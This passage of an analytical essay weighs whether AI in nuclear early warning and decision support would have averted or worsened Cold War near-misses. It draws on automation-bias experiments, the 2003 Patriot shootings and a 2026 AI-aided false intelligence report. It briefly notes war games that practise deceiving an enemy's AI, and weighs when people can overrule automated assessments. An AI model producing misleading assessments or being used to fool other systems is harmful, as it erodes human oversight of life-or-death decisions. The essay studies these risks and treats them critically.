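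| Leaders recognised the exercise, as Miles argues | Creates an alarm that they did not have, though they might ignore it | Makes almost no difference | Probably looks like a show of strength at first, but becomes harder to dismiss |
| Leaders were calm, but air units made serious preparations | Most dangerous if its warnings reach air commanders | Useful if it reaches the same commanders | Raises the risk of an accident or a local clash |

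If Miles is right, there was almost no danger for AI on the Soviet side to avert, and it could mainly have made things worse. People who believe the world came close to war therefore have more reason both to hope that a good AI would have helped and to fear a bad one. Automatic matching by the Americans looks harmful in every row. It would have helped only if the Soviet Union had been planning to attack, and there is no good evidence that it was.

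A calming AI could also have prevented a possible benefit of the incident, which Kaplan credits with turning Reagan towards talks. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled that the Soviet reaction was on the President's mind during the Asian trip. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. If AI had prevented the Soviet alert, Reagan would have had one less reason to reconsider, but he would still have had others, including Gordievsky's reports and *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that had left him "greatly depressed" a month before the exercise.

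## Would people have overruled an AI as they overruled their instruments?

An AI that recommended matching the Soviet alert in November 1983 would have done no harm if Perroots had talked his commander out of following it. Many of the replays similarly depend on people overruling the AI. Petrov distrusted a new satellite system, and American duty officers distrusted displays that disagreed with the sensors. A more capable machine with a better record would have been harder to doubt, and people would usually have been right to believe it.

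### What the doubters relied on

| Who doubted | Reasons for the doubt | What an AI might have done to those reasons |
|---|---|---|
| American duty officers, 1979 and 1980 | The sensors had detected nothing, and in 1980 the missile counts made no sense | Supplied the sensor check sooner, but hidden the odd counts behind a summary |
| Petrov, September 1983 | He knew the system's weaknesses, five missiles seemed too few, and the radars showed none | Replaced the software he distrusted, and perhaps hidden the number of missiles behind a single probability |
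| Arkhipov, October 1962 | He reportedly saw that the Americans were signalling | Supplied the same message to the men below deck |
| Perroots, November 1983 | He thought there was too little evidence to justify an alert | Replaced it with fuller evidence, which might have favoured an alert |

Of the reasons officers had for overruling their instruments, evidence from a second source is the most likely to still apply with an AI, because an officer can check the radars however good the satellite software is. But he has to be able to see the radar data separately. Armed forces would probably want an AI to combine all the sensors into one assessment, and an officer who received only that assessment would have nothing to compare it with.

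Petrov doubted the warning partly because he knew the system's weaknesses. With an AI, this would probably be the first reason for doubt that an officer would lose. An officer today might know that neural networks sometimes misclassify images but be unable to tell whether a particular image had been misclassified. Petrov's argument about the number of missiles would hold up better because it was based on American strategy rather than Soviet software, but he could make it only because his display showed the number.

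### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's good advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which was equally likely to be right or wrong, and could change their answer. They were told that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

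People changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with over 25% for people who had identified none. But changing an answer was often right, so these rates do not measure automation bias directly.

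A later experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), did measure it. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

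This is fairly good news about military training, though the cadets also knew more about AI and were better at the task. They were also almost twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested. That is sensible, but it means a machine's good reputation would make people less likely to overrule its rare mistakes.

The risk in a warning centre could be higher than these figures suggest. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while a duty officer would probably see the machine's assessment first. Participants could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft. Petrov's situation was more like the harder rounds, which the figures exclude because one of the identifying features was hidden and nobody could reliably verify the answer.

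Neither experiment used a language model, which could also have argued for its answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which some kinds of explanation made people more likely to trust AI when they shouldn't, especially if they knew little about it. In that research, the best protection was to make people verify the output independently.

### Do people ignore a machine that is right?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures make algorithm aversion look far more common than automation bias, but they probably overstate how common it is. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about what the design would produce if the count included every easier round with AI advice, even rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The count therefore seems to treat cadets who were already right, and had no reason to switch,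 as having rejected good advice.

In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, overruled the machine as Petrov had, but relied on a mistaken judgement of their own.

On 3 June 1980, NORAD's "all clear" did not end the alarm, even though it came from people whose job was to assess the sensors. Officers would probably not have trusted the same message more if it had come from an AI. A replay of the near-misses therefore has to allow for the possibility that an AI correctly reports no attack and a frightened officer does not believe it.

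### The Patriot shootings

The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides a check on the experiments. The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Its software was not AI in the modern sense, but its crews also had to decide whether to believe an automated classification.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

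They could check very little in that time. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment was faulty and did not reply. The Patriot battery also lacked codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture.

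Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had included little about false alarms. If the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules.

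Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire before somebody had taken a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

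The second case is more worrying for nuclear command because the officer had not decided to trust the machine and may not have known that he was letting it fire. In any system that mixes human approval with automatic steps, people need to know exactly which of their actions will trigger those steps.

Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the war, compared with 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had misclassified one flight in a thousand, it would have produced 41 false missiles, more than four for every real one. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that almost any aircraft over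 Iraq had to be American or British. But knowing this would have helped the crews only if they had suspected that the missile on their screen might be an aircraft.

People deferred to the machine here partly because of policy, as they did at Strategic Air Command in 1980. Kahn and colleagues likewise blame the organisation, not the operator's psychology, when procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. Petrov's superiors had at least left him room to report his own judgement.

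### The better the machine, the less practice

After the shootings, an American general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring. They become complacent when a system works for long periods, take longer to notice when something goes wrong, and lose the skills needed to take over.

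Automation bias gets worse as the machine improves, because people are less likely to look for mistakes when they rarely find any. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

An AI that handled routine alarms could have left American officers with little practice at questioning warnings. In 1979 and early 1980, they held about seven conferences a day, nearly all about harmless events. If an AI had settled 99% of these by itself, officers would have held about one every two weeks, shared between all the shifts. That would have saved a great deal of work, but each officer might have had only a few chances a year to question a warning.

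With a very good detector, officers would get no practice with real errors. The detector in the earlier example gave a false alarm about once every three years. A detector with a hundredth as many false alarms would give one about every 270 years, so no officer would ever have seen one. When an alarm did come, an officer who dismissed it, as Petrov did, would have about a 50% chance of being wrong.

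Officers would therefore be justified in distrusting the machine somewhat less. The danger is that they would assume a machine that is usually right must be right this time, and act on a 50% chance as if it were a certainty.

Exercises can replace some of the missing experience. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

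### Accurate information can mislead too

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that AI can do harm even when it is right. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on security and technology, think AI could worsen existing weaknesses in human judgement, partly by sending leaders warnings, images and reports faster than they can absorb them. In one of their examples, an AI correctly detects that missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack. Much the same could have happened with the real Soviet preparations during Able Archer.

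*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans on psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and a nuclear strike on a city that would end it sooner, with no more American troops killed. The strike was supported by 31.6% of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of a separate group told it would kill 2 million.

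The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but total support for using either one rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller strike. Slovic and Lin conclude that the comparison made 100,000 deaths look more acceptable.

This is a serious problem for AI decision support because such systems would often produce lists of options. If an AI had offered Kennedy a full air campaign, a limited strike on the missile sites and a blockade, the limited strike might have looked moderate simply because the full campaign was on the list, even if every fact in the list was correct. Kennedy's human advisers gave him a similar range of options, though, and nobody in the survey used an AI. The survey is good evidence that the choice of options matters, but it does not show that AI would make the problem worse.

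The overload argument fits some Cold War cases better than others. Petrov and the American duty officers had too little time, and more reports could have hurt their judgment. Perroots lacked the intelligence about Poland, and Savitsky on B-59 had almost no information.

A case from 2026 combines several of these worries. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the claim was false and that AI had helped to produce the report. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American forces had prepared to intercept the ship and that an analyst had misidentified the cargo. Officials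 found the error shortly before the operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts this case with the comforting story of Petrov. People caught the mistake, which is some evidence that they can remain distrustful of AI. But they caught it late, and planning to board a ship allows more time for checking than a missile warning does.

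### Could an AI do the doubting?

Armed forces could also use AI to search for innocent explanations whenever an alarm sounds. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. This use might be one of the better opportunities.

The historical false alarms suit this idea because several had causes that could have been looked up. The moon's position over Greenland in 1960 was predictable, as was the sun's alignment with the Soviet satellite in 1983. In November 1979, NORAD was running a test. A program could check the positions of the sun and moon, the catalogue of falling satellites, the test schedule and the state of the computers within seconds, at any hour and without deferring to rank.

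An AI used as a second opinion would need its own connection to the sensors, and ideally different developers and training data from the system it checks. Its most useful output would be specific statements that an officer could check without having to trust the AI, such as "the sun is directly behind this launch site; if the missiles are real, the radars should detect them by 00:30".

The sceptic would also have to flag false alarms more often than real attacks. Suppose it flags 90% of false alarms as doubtful, but also 10% of real attacks. If an officer starts with a 50% probability of attack, a flag lowers it to 10%. If the sceptic flags 90% of both, the probability stays at 50%, and officers would soon learn to ignore the flags. Nobody can measure how often it would flag a real nuclear attack. Chatham House describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to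 showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions.

Procedures would have to give the sceptic's doubts some effect, which Strategic Air Command's rules would not have done in June 1980. A sensible rule might let crews go to their aircraft despite those doubts, but require a person to answer them before anyone took a step that would be hard to reverse. Officers could also record their own assessment before seeing the machine's, as the participants in the experiments did.

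Even a well-designed sceptic could make a false alarm more convincing by failing to flag it. With the same invented numbers, the probability of attack rises from 50% to 90% when the sceptic does not flag an alarm. That increase is justified only if the present alarm resembles the ones used to test the sceptic. In September 1983, a sceptic whose designers had not thought of sunlight on high clouds might have found nothing wrong, and Petrov would then have had to overrule it as well as the warning system.

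## In what ways does the method mislead?

The replays so far compare imagined machines with people who got through the incident without a nuclear war, so the machine can at best equal their record. Other features of the method favour the machine, and several of these biases are strong enough to reverse a replay's conclusion.

### Replaying a lucky history

Studying only histories in which no nuclear war occurred distorts the results, a problem called survivorship bias. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates the general problem with a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet, because nobody who had died of a heart attack could have been in the group.

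Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Cold War contained 100 serious incidents, and that each had a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war with people in charge and a 1% chance with AI. People would get through all 100 about 13% of the time (0.98^100). Suppose they did, and an analyst then replays this lucky history with AI.

If each of 100 incidents had a 2% chance of war with people in charge and a 1% chance with AI, AI would be twice as safe. But an analyst who simulated every outcome anew would get one war on average from the AI replay. Because the historical record contains none, the analyst would wrongly conclude that AI would have made the Cold War more dangerous.

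The method misleads when it compares simulated AI outcomes with the historical human record. If the analyst simulated the human outcomes too, people would start two wars on average, and the AI would correctly look safer. A record without a nuclear war does not mean that people's risk was zero. Even at a 3% risk per incident, they would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 incidents without a war.

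The result changes if the risks are correlated. Suppose that in half of possible Cold Wars, cautious leaders and good procedures keep the risk at 0.5% per incident, and that in the other half it is 3.5%. The average is still 2%, but people now get through all 100 incidents about 32% of the time. When they do, there is a 96% chance that they were in the safer kind of Cold War. If AI halves the risk in both kinds, it would start about 0.3 wars on average in the histories that people survived. An analyst who used the AI's average risk of 1% would still expect one war, about three times too many.

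Human and machine failures can also be correlated within an incident, for example if the same freak reflection misleads both. In the extreme case, the AI would start a war only where people would have started one, so it would start none in a history where people started none.

| How the risks are related (illustrative) | Chance that people get through all 100 incidents | Wars to expect from AI in a history that people survived |
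|---|---|---|
| All independent | 13% | 1 |
| Some Cold Wars safer than others | 32% | about 0.3 |
| AI fails only where people would also have failed | 13% | 0 |

A replay that keeps the recorded circumstances and changes only the machine is therefore fairer than one that draws new outcomes at random. But it can never show the AI avoiding war better than people did, because the recorded circumstances include whatever luck people had. To test the AI in less lucky histories, the analyst has to vary the circumstances and put both people and the AI through them, for example by moving the Soviet missile launches of March 1980 to the morning of the chip failure in June.

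*We live in the luckiest timeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes survivorship bias much further. It argues that survivors can learn almost nothing about such risks, because they could never have found themselves in a history that ended in extinction. Thomas disagrees. He thinks people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and that a long run without a catastrophe is evidence that catastrophes are rare, just as 1,000 tails in a row are evidence that a coin seldom lands heads. Someone who at first thought the risk of war per incident was equally likely to be 2% or 0.2% should be about 86% confident in the lower figure after 100 incidents without a war.

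Thomas has the better argument, and it is even stronger for nuclear war, which would not necessarily kill everyone. A comment in the online discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* points out that a war could have destroyed most of the United States and the Soviet Union while people elsewhere survived. Those survivors could have written a history that included the war.

### No incident contains a real attack

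The alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983 were all false, so a machine that always answered "false alarm" would have been right every time without examining any data. A good detector, which catches nearly all attacks but occasionally raises a false alarm, would sooner or later score worse on such cases.

The same test overstates how well people judge warnings, because an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have matched Petrov's result on 26 September. Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* reports that on 2 November 1962 the CIA received the telephone signal that its Soviet agent Oleg Penkovsky had agreed to send if he was convinced that an attack was imminent. Soviet authorities had arrested Penkovsky 11 days earlier, and no attack came. The episode doesn't show how the CIA would have handled the same signal before a real attack.

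The harm from a missed attack depends on the country's launch policy. A country that plans to wait for explosions before retaliating would lose the chance to move its bombers and leaders to safety, but could still respond with whatever survived. One that relies on firing its missiles before they are hit could lose most of them. An enemy that learned the warning system never reported attacks might also be more tempted to attack, so the machine with the perfect score could make war more likely.

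Testers can fill this gap only with substitutes, such as recordings of missile tests and of missiles fired in regional wars, and simulated attacks. If a machine detects 300 simulated attacks without a miss, they can be about 95% confident it would miss fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind. But a real enemy would look for a kind of attack the designers had not imagined.

Testers should report missed attacks and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy score depends on the mix of cases. A machine that always answers "false alarm" scores 100% on the Cold War record and 50% on a test in which half the cases are attacks.

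### What the record leaves out

The famous near-misses are mostly cases in which people caught a machine's mistake, which is largely why they are famous. In other cases, people made the mistake. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and told NORAD that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa at 9:02 a.m. Phillips explains that the other radars that should have checked the report were not operating, and that the office that normally warned the station about passing satellites had been given other work during the crisis. A modern system with a satellite catalogue might well have prevented this alarm, but the incident is seldom mentioned in arguments about AI and has no hero.

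Studying routine alarms would help correct the bias that comes from choosing cases for their drama. A random sample of the American alarm conferences of 1979 and 1980 would show how often AI agreed with the officers and how much time it saved. It would contain hardly any dangerous cases, though, so it could supplement the famous incidents but not replace them.

Secrecy distorts the record too. Phillips's list deals almost entirely with American and allied forces, and he assumes the Soviet side had as many mishaps. Even the American record has gaps. A Soviet spacecraft exploded in orbit on 24 October 1962, and the British astronomer Bernard Lovell later wrote that the explosion had led the United States to believe a massive missile attack was under way. The logs that could confirm this were still classified when Phillips wrote. He also suspects that people kept many incidents quiet to avoid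 blame. If so, the known cases probably make people look better than they were.

New documents can change the list of incidents to replay. An analyst in 1985 would have left out B-59, because the story of its nuclear torpedo became widely known only in 2002. Many Soviet files on Able Archer remain closed because they describe intelligence methods or command procedures that Russia may still use. The United States withdrew a published volume of diplomatic papers because of a handful of documents on the exercise.

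The historian Vojtech Mastny found that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shredded many documents in late 1989 but spared those that showed its agents to be competent or cast them as peacemakers. Miles's case that the Warsaw Pact recognised Able Archer as an exercise does not rest on the surviving Stasi files alone, since the Politburo's records do not mention Able Archer either. But a replay that replaces the East German analysts with an AI may be comparing the AI with an unusually flattering portrait of them.

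Participants' memories can also mislead. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff in 1983, said in an interview that he could not remember Able Archer, but named Autumn Forge and Reforger, the larger exercises around it, as the most dangerous. A researcher who searched only for "Able Archer" would miss this evidence of concern.

### Heroes and small numbers

Stories built around one person make the outcome seem to depend on that person. A commentary published by the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, claims that Petrov did not report the alert and that a retaliatory strike "would have been almost certain" if he had. Neither claim fits the better evidence, since the alarm had already gone to the General Staff automatically and several people above him would have had to make mistakes before a strike. The commentary uses the incident to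 argue for keeping humans in the loop. Phillips also writes that Petrov decided not to report the warning, and misdates the incident to 23 September.

A replay can also mislead by comparing the AI only with the hero, such as Petrov. He believed that most of his colleagues would have started a war. According to Buchanan and Imbrie, he was the only officer at his post with a civilian education, and he was on duty by sheer luck. If that is true, it is more useful to compare the AI with all the officers on the duty roster. Suppose that 30% of them would have dismissed the alarm and that an AI had a 60% chance of doing so. The AI would be worse than Petrov, who did dismiss it, but twice as likely to dismiss it as an officer picked at random from the roster.

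There are also very few incidents to replay. Podvig, in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, says there are "not many, but some" real examples of how people, organisations and information interact in nuclear decisions. A machine that failed in 45% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of handling five in a row without failing, so a perfect score on the five groups of cases here would be weak evidence that it was safe.

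The list contains fewer separate cases than it appears to. Eleven of the twenty mishaps Phillips lists belong to the Cuban missile crisis. The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from the same chip, and Petrov's alarm and Able Archer happened within seven weeks in the same tense autumn. An analyst can check how much this matters by treating each cluster as a single case, or by leaving out one cluster at a time and seeing whether the overall verdict changes.

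### Was it luck or good safeguards?

Whether an AI would have reduced the danger also depends on how lucky people were to avoid war. If the risk of war with people in charge was 2% per incident, an AI with a 1% risk would have halved it. If it was 0.2%, the same AI would have made it five times as high.

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist, thinks people badly underrate luck. His *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) reviews research on how far anyone can predict or control a nuclear crisis, and warns that overconfidence in that control is itself a danger. *Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow and Pelopidas, 2023) uses counterfactuals to argue that the risk of unintended, runaway escalation was higher than most people assume. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion from documents and interviews, and credits individuals who often acted against protocol.

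Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examined 37 supposed crises and 12 technical incidents. He argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, behaved prudently, and that the incidents were much further from war than their reputation suggests.

Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy also thought that the risk in 1962 was small, given "the prudence and unchallenged final control of the two leaders". He could still be right about the risk, but Phillips has good evidence that the leaders had less control than he thought. Early in the crisis the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with NATO's supreme commander not to put the alliance on alert, to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. Several subordinate commanders raised the alert anyway at bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain. The head of British Bomber Command later raised the readiness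 of his nuclear forces so that they could launch in 15 minutes, without authorisation from Macmillan or the defence minister.

The absence of war cannot settle the argument, because its strength as evidence depends on how many independent incidents there were. With 100, a clean record would be about six times as likely at a risk of 0.2% per incident as at 2%, which would be fairly good evidence for Tertrais. With only ten, it would be 1.2 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. People don't agree on the number of incidents, and Unal et al. (2022), in a research paper for Chatham House, acknowledge a great deal of debate about what counts as a near-miss and whether certain cases were close.

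Experts also tend to judge the cases by their theories. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017), Tetlock and Lebow found that experts with strong theoretical commitments and a preference for settled explanations were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly turned out differently. Someone convinced that nuclear deterrence works will probably find reasons why an AI's mistake would not have escalated. The historian Francis Gavin is more modest. In the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* (2020), he writes that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war, and points out that historians still disagree about what caused the First World War.

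A replay can at least include two verdicts, one assuming that people were lucky and one assuming that the safeguards were sound. It can also record how many checks remained when an alarm was stopped. An alarm stopped at the first of five separate checks was less dangerous than one stopped at the last, whether or not anyone can put a percentage on the danger.

### Choosing the machine

The 1% risk assigned to the AI in the worked example was only illustrative. Replays of real incidents make a similar assumption about the AI, usually in words. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* assumes that a computer in Petrov's place "would have followed proper protocol", and mentions analysts who think that war might have resulted. Brookings assumes a machine that has learned the doctrine of its day. Both machines lack Petrov's judgement by definition, so they unsurprisingly do worse than he did.

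The argument that AI would have helped has the same flaw, because an analyst can reach either verdict by choosing which machine to imagine. Brookings concedes that "very good AI" might have shown restraint, but we could only tell that a machine was very good in this sense by seeing it show restraint.

AI Frontiers objects that many studies also give the machine a power no government would hand over. It argues that political leaders are usually confident in their own judgement and would not leave the most important decision of their lives to software. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, though such notices may not reveal the most secret projects. The objection is a good reason to give less weight to replays in which the AI launches the missiles. It is less persuasive about early warning and advice, where a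 machine can do harm without authority to fire.

The best protection is to replay each incident with a range of machines and report where the verdict changes. For 1983, the range could include a classifier that had never been trained on reflected sunlight, one that had, and one that could answer "uncertain". It helps if someone other than the analyst specifies the machines before the replay starts. An AI company and a critic of military AI could each describe the system they expect an air force to buy. A verdict that held for both systems would be much more credible than one based on either system alone.

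### Knowing the ending

An analyst who knows that Petrov was right will tend to see his reasons as good ones. If the missiles had been real, the same reasons would look terrible. He would have dismissed a warning rated at the highest level of confidence because he disliked the new satellites, thought the attack was too small and expected confirmation from radars that could not yet have detected anything.

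Petrov's memories may have the same problem. Chatham House suggests that a single interpretation could have dominated his thinking, and that he may not have realised at the time how uncertain the situation was. If so, the 50% chance of an attack that he later remembered may be an estimate he made afterwards. A replay that uses this figure in Bayes' theorem, as the earlier examples did, should therefore be run with other values too.

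Hindsight affects every step of a replay. The analyst knows which sensor was wrong, and so imagines an AI that checks that sensor. Language models that play the leaders or grade the results may also have been trained on accounts of how the incident ended. One safeguard is to define better and worse outcomes in advance. Before working out what the AI would have done on 3 June 1980, for example, the analyst could write down that any alarm longer than 33 minutes counts as worse and any alarm shorter than 20 counts as better. Otherwise, if the replay produces a longer alarm with fewer bombers on alert, the analyst can easily decide afterward that the number of bombers was what mattered.

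A blind test is better still. A panel would receive a mix of historical false alarms and simulated attacks, with names and dates changed, and would judge each machine's advice before learning which were which. This would also test for missed attacks, because the panel could no longer assume that restraint was always right.

Disguising a sensor case takes more than changing a few names. Petrov's alarm depended on the exact positions of the sun, the satellite and the clouds over Montana. If the organisers moved the alarm to another month or missile field without recalculating that geometry, they would remove the evidence that a good machine could have used. If they kept the original geometry, an expert on the incident might recognise the case. The best panellists would therefore be sensor specialists who had not studied the Cold War.

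Its members could also practise judging probabilities. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), based on a study of about 2,000 national security officials, reports that they were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Just two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, which is encouraging. However, the training did not address hindsight, and better forecasters might still judge a case poorly when they know how it ended.

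### Would everything else have stayed the same?

All the replays add an AI and hold most other things constant. This is reasonable over a few minutes but not over several years, because governments change their plans when they get better warning.

Early-warning technology has changed nuclear policy before. Blair (2014) writes that satellites and radars made it possible to adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads explode, first in the United States and then in the Soviet Union. Podvig disagrees about the Soviet Union, because he thinks Moscow planned to wait for explosions, but neither country could have launched on warning without warning systems. Blair adds, drawing on the recollections of Lee Butler, a former commander of the American strategic forces, that a president in a crisis would have needed far more will to withhold an attack than to authorise one.

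An AI that raised fewer false alarms could therefore increase the risk of war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has ten serious false alarms in a decade, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to a launch. The total risk is about 1%. If an AI reduces the ten false alarms to one, but leaders now trust their warning system enough that a false alarm has a 3% chance of leading to a launch, the total risk triples. Greater trust could also lower the risk, if leaders felt able to keep fewer bombers ready.

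The opponent would change as well. A Soviet Union with modern classifiers in 1983 would probably have faced an America with classifiers and weapons that were just as modern. AI Frontiers describes gliding missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and could cut a leader's time to decide to less than ten minutes. It also reports that Chinese war games have included practice in deceiving an enemy's AI. American planners who knew that Moscow relied on an image classifier would have had a reason to learn how to fool it, and Soviet officers would have had to wonder whether missiles were coming even when their screens showed none.

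Adding a safety device can also create new ways to fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are bound to happen in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to step in, and Sagan applied this to nuclear weapons. *Meltdown Proof*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a civilian example at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. Its builders had added a zirconium liner to protect against a meltdown. In 1966 the liner blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, and both partly melted.

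Phillips describes several nuclear cases, taking many of his details from Sagan. On 25 October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear that he took for an intruder climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm that rang automatically at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a miswired alarm sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills at that alert level and believed that war had begun. A car raced out and stopped the aircraft as they were starting down the runway.

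Another device, the bomb alarm, used sensors near cities and bases to show a red light at command posts if they detected a nuclear flash. During the power cut in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, the sensors affected should all have shown yellow, for a lost connection, but faulty circuits made two of them, in different cities, show red. The government's emergency planning centre went on full alert, though the military apparently did not.

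Sagan later gave three reasons why adding guards at nuclear sites can backfire, and all three apply to AI. The design researcher Don Norman lists them in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). They are common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once; shirking, in which each guard relies on the rest; and overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. An AI could rely on the same corrupted data feed as its operators, encourage them to check less, and make their leaders think that launch on warning had become safe.

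Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three arguments that extra guards can backfire. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied to Sagan that such arguments show only that planners have to think carefully about numbers, not that more guards would fail to bring a substantial benefit. The same applies to AI. A list of ways it could backfire is a reason to look for them, but it is little evidence of whether the good effects would outweigh the bad.

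Examining a system one part at a time may miss some failures. Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, analysed the errors and incidents of the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that nuclear deterrence can fail as a whole without an obvious failure in any component. A classifier could therefore pass every test in isolation and still be dangerous once officers, rules and rival systems had changed in response to it.

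A replay that adds AI to an incident but changes nothing else assumes that neither side would have adapted to it. Researchers can allow for adaptation by running each incident twice. In the first version, the AI has just arrived and everyone follows the old rules. In the second, it has been in service for ten years, and people who know the forces involved propose how alert levels, launch plans and the opponent's tactics would have changed. The second version is far more speculative and needs a separate verdict.

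A false alarm in 1961 shows how much the length of a replay matters. On 24 November, Strategic Air Command lost every link to NORAD and to the early-warning radars. The backup lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the country started their engines. A B-52 flying near Thule then radioed the radar stations and reported that there had been no attack.

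On 21 January 1968, a B-52 relaying messages for the Thule station caught fire and crashed seven miles away with nuclear weapons on board. The weapons' conventional explosives went off, and designers at the time could not guarantee that this would never cause a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion would have turned the bomb alarm red and cut both the direct radio link and the link through the bomber, exactly as a successful attack would have. An analyst who replayed only the 1961 incident would have counted the bomber as a safeguard and missed the danger it also created.
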